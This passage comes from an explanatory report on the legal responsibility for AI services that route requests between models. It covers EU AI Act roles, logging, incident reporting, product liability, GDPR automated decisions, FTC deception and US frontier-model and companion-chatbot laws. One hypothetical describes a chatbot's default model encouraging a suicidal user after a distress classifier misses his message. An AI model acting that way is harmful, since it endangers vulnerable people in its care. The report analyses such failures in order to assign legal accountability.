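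Providers could offer better proof. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes a separate watermark for each model, hidden in the reasoning summary shown to the user. An auditor who holds the key can test whether a summary fits the model the provider named. The method works only if the provider agrees to install the watermarks.

Cai and colleagues consider trusted hardware the most robust option. A protected area of the processor runs the model and issues a certificate identifying the exact software and weights it loaded. In their test with a small Llama model, this reduced the server's total output by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by about 15% with one. Customers would have to trust the chip maker instead of the AI company and would need a published fingerprint of the genuine weights to compare with the certificate.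 For a service with a router, the certificate would also have to cover the router and its classifiers. Otherwise, it could prove that Opus 4.8 wrote an answer without showing which rule sent the request to it.

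## Who answers for a routed answer in law

Most AI laws place duties on the company that made a model, the company that sells a system built on it, or the business that uses the system. One routed answer can involve several companies in each role. An insurer's chatbot might run on one company's software, which sends each question through a second company's router to a third company's model, with a fourth company's model as the fallback. If a customer acts on a harmful answer, each company in the chain can blame another.

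By December 2026, no known court ruling or regulator's decision had depended on how an AI service routed a request, though one may exist, since small claims and private arbitrations are easy to miss. Lawyers therefore mostly have to apply rules written for other problems. The table lists the main rules. The dates for the EU's AI Act come from ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, which includes the changes made in July 2026.

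| Rule | Who it mainly binds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | The model's provider | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider and the business using it | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring; from 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of products and components | Covers products first marketed or used after 8 December 2026 |
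| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Whoever decides how to use personal data | In force since 2018 |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Companies that deal with consumers | In force |
| California's frontier-model law, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | From 1 January 2027 |
| New York's and California's companion-chatbot laws | The chatbot's operator | In force since November 2025 and January 2026 |
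| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Lifted on 30 June 2026 |

### The model and the system in the AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose model, such as the one behind Fable 5, from an AI system, the product that people use. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a chat window. The Act doesn't define routers, but a router is most naturally read as one of those components. Responsibility for its mistakes should therefore fall mainly on whoever provides the system.

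For ChatGPT and Claude, the same company provides the models, the router and the app. Other products are harder to classify. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) divides the companies involved into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. A company that only runs a router for other businesses comes closest to an integrator, though it may never sell a finished product under its own name. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report by the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that supply chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the Act's roles suggest.

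Model providers must document their models and give information to companies that build on them. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. They must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine model providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, test a model and require a provider to restrict or withdraw it.

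A router can interfere with such a test. An official who tested Fable 5's hacking skills through the public API would mostly be blocked or get answers from Opus 4.8. The Act lets the Commission request deeper technical access, which it would probably need to test a model with a fallback.

The Act also requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system. It doesn't require them to name the model, so an undisclosed switch between two models doesn't break that rule.

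The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT and Claude. A product that routes between its maker's own model and a rival's is harder to classify, and could conceivably fall under the AI Office for some answers and a national authority for others.

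The AI Office can order a company under its supervision to explain its systems and to keep any data needed for an investigation. Such an order could stop Anthropic from deleting conversations after the usual 30 days, but it can't restore those already deleted.

### A bank whose router uses an untested model

The Act lists checking whether a person is creditworthy as a high-risk use. In a hypothetical case, a bank launches a credit tool in January 2028, a month after the duties for high-risk uses begin. A separate company runs the tool's router, which chooses between model A and model B. The bank has tested both and described them in its technical file, the documentation that the Act requires for a high-risk system. In March the routing company adds model C, from a new vendor, because it is cheaper. The router sends 2% of the applications to C. C gives a low score to a woman who could easily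 have repaid her loan, so the bank refuses her application.

The bank is the tool's provider because it had the tool built and put it into service under its own name. It is also the deployer, the Act's term for a business that uses a system in its work, so it has both sets of duties. Its technical file is now wrong about one decision in 50.

Adding C may also have changed who the provider is. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a third party that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system becomes its provider in place of the original one. A modification is substantial if it wasn't foreseen in the original assessment and either affects the system's compliance or changes the system's purpose. C wasn't foreseen in the bank's assessment. Whether it affects compliance depends on how accurate and fair it is, which nobody has tested.

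On a literal reading, a routing company could become legally responsible for a bank's credit tool by adding one model to a list. A court might well reject that result, because the bank chose a service whose list could change and so arguably made the modification itself. Either way, the tool would need a new assessment if the change was substantial.

The bank could have prevented this by limiting credit applications to A and B in its contract with the routing company. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each company that supplies part of it, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. The July amendment added AI models to the parts the article names. It is less clear whether the bank also needs an agreement with the vendor of C, which deals only with the routing company and may not know that its model is scoring loan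 applicants.

If a software company had instead sold the tool to the bank and the bank's own engineers had added C, the bank would probably become the provider. The software company would lose that role but would still have to help, including by telling the bank about the tool's known limitations and failure modes.

In the original example, the responsibilities would probably divide like this.

| | Bank | Routing company | Vendor of model C |
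|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Provider and deployer | Supplier, or possibly the new provider | Provider of a general-purpose model |
| Main duties | Testing, technical file, logs, human oversight, telling applicants about the tool | Those in its written agreement with the bank | Documentation for companies that build on C |
| Information it is likely to hold | The application and the final decision | The reason the router chose C | C's training and known weaknesses |

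### Logs and incident reports

The bank can correct its mistake only if it knows which applications went to C. Under the logging rule on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to automatically record events, including those that help identify risks or substantial modifications and those that help the provider and deployer monitor the system.

Article 12 doesn't mention the answering model. Its only detailed list of what to log, which includes the start and end of each use, applies to certain biometric systems. But a log could hardly contain a clearer sign of a substantial modification than an answer from a model missing from the technical file, so a bank that didn't record which model answered would struggle to defend its logs. If the tool had handled 100,000 applications, a bank without model names in its log would have to recheck all of them rather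 than just the 2,000 that C scored.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that even logs that record model versions are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation and weak oversight. The bank's log might show that C scored the application and that a loan officer confirmed the refusal, but not whether the officer had any real chance to question the score. This is a good argument for keeping fuller records, though those records would go well beyond what the wording of Article 12 clearly requires.

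Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep these logs for at least six months, and banks keep them with the records that financial law already requires. Both articles cover only logs under the provider's or deployer's own control. If the routing company is neither, but holds the only record of which model answered, neither article clearly obliges it to keep that record, so the bank has to require this by contract.

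The bank may also have to report what happened. A single wrong refusal is probably not a "serious incident" under the Act, but it could be one if C had broken rules that protect fundamental rights, for instance by marking down applicants of one ethnic origin. The bank would have to report such an incident as soon as it established a likely link to the tool, and within 15 days of learning of the incident. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu also gives shorter limits of 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

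The provider has to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The bank would want to remove C at once, but it should first save the router's settings and C's exact version.

Article 73 has formally applied since August 2026, and the European Commission published draft guidance on it in *AI Act* (2025), a consultation notice. But the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027, so there is probably nothing to report under Article 73 yet.

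A bank that launched its tool before that date might avoid most of these duties for years. The Digital Omnibus preserves a grace period for high-risk systems already on the market, but a system loses it when its design changes significantly. The Omnibus describes this rule in terms of individual units of the same type and model, which suits mass-produced machines better than an online service whose models change every few months. If adding C counts as a significant change, the grace period ends that day. Otherwise, a bank could gradually replace every model behind an old router and keep its exemption.

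### Compensation for a harmful answer

The AI Act doesn't give the woman compensation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, provides compensation for some kinds of harm, and the injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The directive treats software as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026.

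The directive originally covered products placed on the market after 9 December, and the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* summary still gives that date. A correction in May 2026 changed this to after 8 December, closing a one-day gap with the old rules. The 1985 directive still covers older products. For a chat service that has been available for years, courts will have to decide whether a new model or router makes it a new product.

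Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that they don't use purely for work. The woman who was refused a loan suffered none of these harms, so she would have to rely on other laws. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

The new directive better fits a case in which a man tells a chatbot that he wants to die, the distress classifier misses the message, and the default model encourages him. If he suffers a recognised psychological injury, he can claim compensation by showing that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused his injury.

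A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. It isn't defective merely because a better product exists, so an answer from a weaker fallback is not a defect in itself. But if a product's purpose is to prevent damage, a court must consider any failure to prevent it. The man could argue that this rule covers a distress router. The company could reply that the product is the whole chatbot, which has many other purposes, and that nobody can expect a classifier to catch every message.

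Several companies may be liable for the same injury. If the damages were €90,000 and the chatbot's maker, the router's supplier and the model's vendor were all liable, the man could recover the full amount from any one of them. The company that paid could then seek a share from the others. Their contracts with one another can't reduce what he receives.

A component maker can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the larger product. The model's vendor might therefore argue that its model was not meant for people in crisis and that the router should have sent the man elsewhere. A company can also normally avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the product went on sale, but not if software or an update under its control caused the defect. So an operator that keeps retuning its router remains responsible for the results.

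### When the routing log is missing

The man probably can't prove which model answered him, but the directive's rules on evidence help him. Once he has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective, and the company has to prove otherwise.

If the company deleted its routing log after 30 days and he sues a year later, the company could argue that it hasn't failed to disclose anything, because the log was no longer at its disposal. If a court accepts that, this presumption doesn't help him, and a company that keeps few records is better off than one that keeps many.

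A court must also presume a defect, or its link to the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. He might show this with screenshots of the conversation and an expert's opinion. The company can rebut the presumption, but if it had deleted the log, it would struggle to show that the router worked properly.

The time limits for suing make it more likely that logs will be missing when a claim is brought. An injured person has three years to sue from when they knew or should have known about the injury, the defect and the company responsible, and generally no more than ten years from when the product went on the market. Even a log kept for the AI Act's six-month minimum could be deleted long before they sue.

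### Automated refusals

Article 22 of the GDPR generally bars decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Exceptions include explicit consent and contractual necessity, but a company that relies on either must still offer human review. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their data and, for such decisions, to meaningful information about the logic involved.

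The EU's Court of Justice has applied both articles to credit scores. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In February 2025 it ruled on the case of a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a formula alone was not enough. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, an authority or court decides what it must disclose.

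These rulings already help the woman who was refused a loan, so she doesn't have to wait until December 2027. If models A and C weigh income differently, an explanation based on A would be wrong for her. A bank that didn't record which model answered can't be sure it is explaining the right one. From 20 November 2026, EU consumer credit rules also let her ask for a person to review an automated assessment.

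It is unsettled whether someone refused trusted access has similar rights. A penetration tester whom Anthropic turned down could use Article 15 to request the personal data in the application file. To claim human review under Article 22, the tester would have to show that software alone made the decision, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI discloses whether software alone makes these decisions. If an identity-checking company's software rejected the tester's passport and Anthropic accepted the result, the SCHUFA ruling suggests that the check itself could count as the decision.

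The tester would also need to show a significant effect. Losing clients because competitors have a tool the tester lacks might qualify, but a hobbyist who gets Opus instead of Fable 5 would have a much weaker case. The GDPR protects individuals, so a company refused a higher tier has no claim of its own.

In the closest precedent about accounts, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found in April 2023 that Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud with little more than symbolic human involvement. Those drivers lost their income from the app. Moving a programmer from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2 is much less serious, and so is mistaking an adult for a teenager if a selfie quickly corrects the error.

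### Undisclosed switches and consumer law

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

ChatGPT's routing of emotional conversations in September 2025 fits this test fairly well, since it overrode, without notice, the model that paying subscribers had picked by name. Their protests are good evidence that the difference mattered. OpenAI could respond that they had bought access to ChatGPT rather than to one model, and that it soon explained the trial publicly.

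Anthropic had a better defence for Fable 5's hidden safeguard, because it disclosed the safeguard on launch day. But the disclosure was in a very long system card, and the FTC has long held that fine print doesn't correct a misleading impression. Anthropic also withdrew the safeguard within days, so a case over it is unlikely.

The FTC's case against AT&T suggests how the agency might treat a silent downgrade. In 2014 it sued the company for slowing the data of customers on "unlimited" plans once they had used a certain amount, without adequately telling them. AT&T agreed in 2019 to pay $60 million. Moving a heavy user to a cheaper model without notice is similar, although a slow download is much easier to measure than a worse answer.

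The closest known case about an AI service is a proposed class action against the AI search company Perplexity. Konnath (2026), in *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim*, reports that two users accuse the company of selling fixed-term subscriptions and then, without notice, "dramatically" reducing what subscribers can use. The claims are unproven, and Konnath's summary doesn't mention a switch between models.

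The EU's Digital Content Directive sets more specific rules for consumer contracts. A company that changes a digital service during a contract generally needs a valid reason stated in the contract, has to tell the customer clearly, and can't charge extra for the change. If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the customer can usually cancel. These rules would probably cover the permanent removal of a model, but it is less certain that they cover a fallback that lasts for one message.

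### American laws on frontier models and companion chatbots

California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a report on each new frontier model, including general restrictions on its use, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties but give developers only 72 hours to report incidents.

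Both laws focus on catastrophic risks from models, so they don't cover an ordinary misrouted question. A router could still matter under SB 53, which prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for the largest developers, about whether they follow their own framework. If one of those developers promised in its framework to use a fallback for questions about biological weapons, then quietly switched the fallback off, the developer could break the law without changing the model.

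New York's and California's companion-chatbot laws hold the operator, the company that offers the chatbot, responsible whichever model answers. The operator must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. That procedure could include a distress router or a default model that responds well. In California, a user harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. It isn't settled whether a general assistant such as ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot. Under California's definition, that depends partly on whether it can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations.

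These laws leave open whether the model's supplier is also liable. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit over her son's suicide proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI and against Google as a possible component supplier. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided the question.

The June 2026 export controls instead targeted two models by name, which stopped people from using Fable 5 for recipes and essays as well as for hacking. The eventual fix was a new classifier, so an order aimed at the service could have required one and perhaps let other uses continue. The government's approach makes more sense if officials doubted that any classifier would be reliable enough.

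### Whether routers need rules of their own

People who think existing law is enough can point out that it already holds the customer-facing company mostly responsible. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a refund, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. By the same logic, a company shouldn't escape liability by blaming the router behind its chatbot. It can use contracts to recover the cost from its suppliers.

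A law about routers might also be out of date before it took effect. OpenAI removed the GPT-5 router from its free plan after four months. The EU has postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses by 16 months, partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

The best argument for new rules is that evidence can be hard to get. A user who never learns of a switch can't complain to the FTC, and the man harmed by the chatbot may find that the log no longer exists. The logging duties cover only high-risk systems and may miss a record held by an outside routing company. Better rules on who pays wouldn't solve this, because courts need to know what happened before they can apply them.

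A narrow rule could fill most of that gap without regulating when a service may route. It could require any service that lets customers choose a model by name to identify the answering model on each reply and keep a short record of every switch for three years, the time limit for product claims. The rule wouldn't need a legal definition of a router, and Anthropic already labels switched answers. The main drawback would be reduced privacy, but the record could leave out the category for ordinary users and still show which model answered.

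The EU could try part of this for high-risk systems without a new law. Article 25 allows the AI Office to publish voluntary template terms for contracts with suppliers of components and services. Those terms could require a routing company to name every model it uses, announce new ones in advance and keep its logs for as long as its customer might face a claim.
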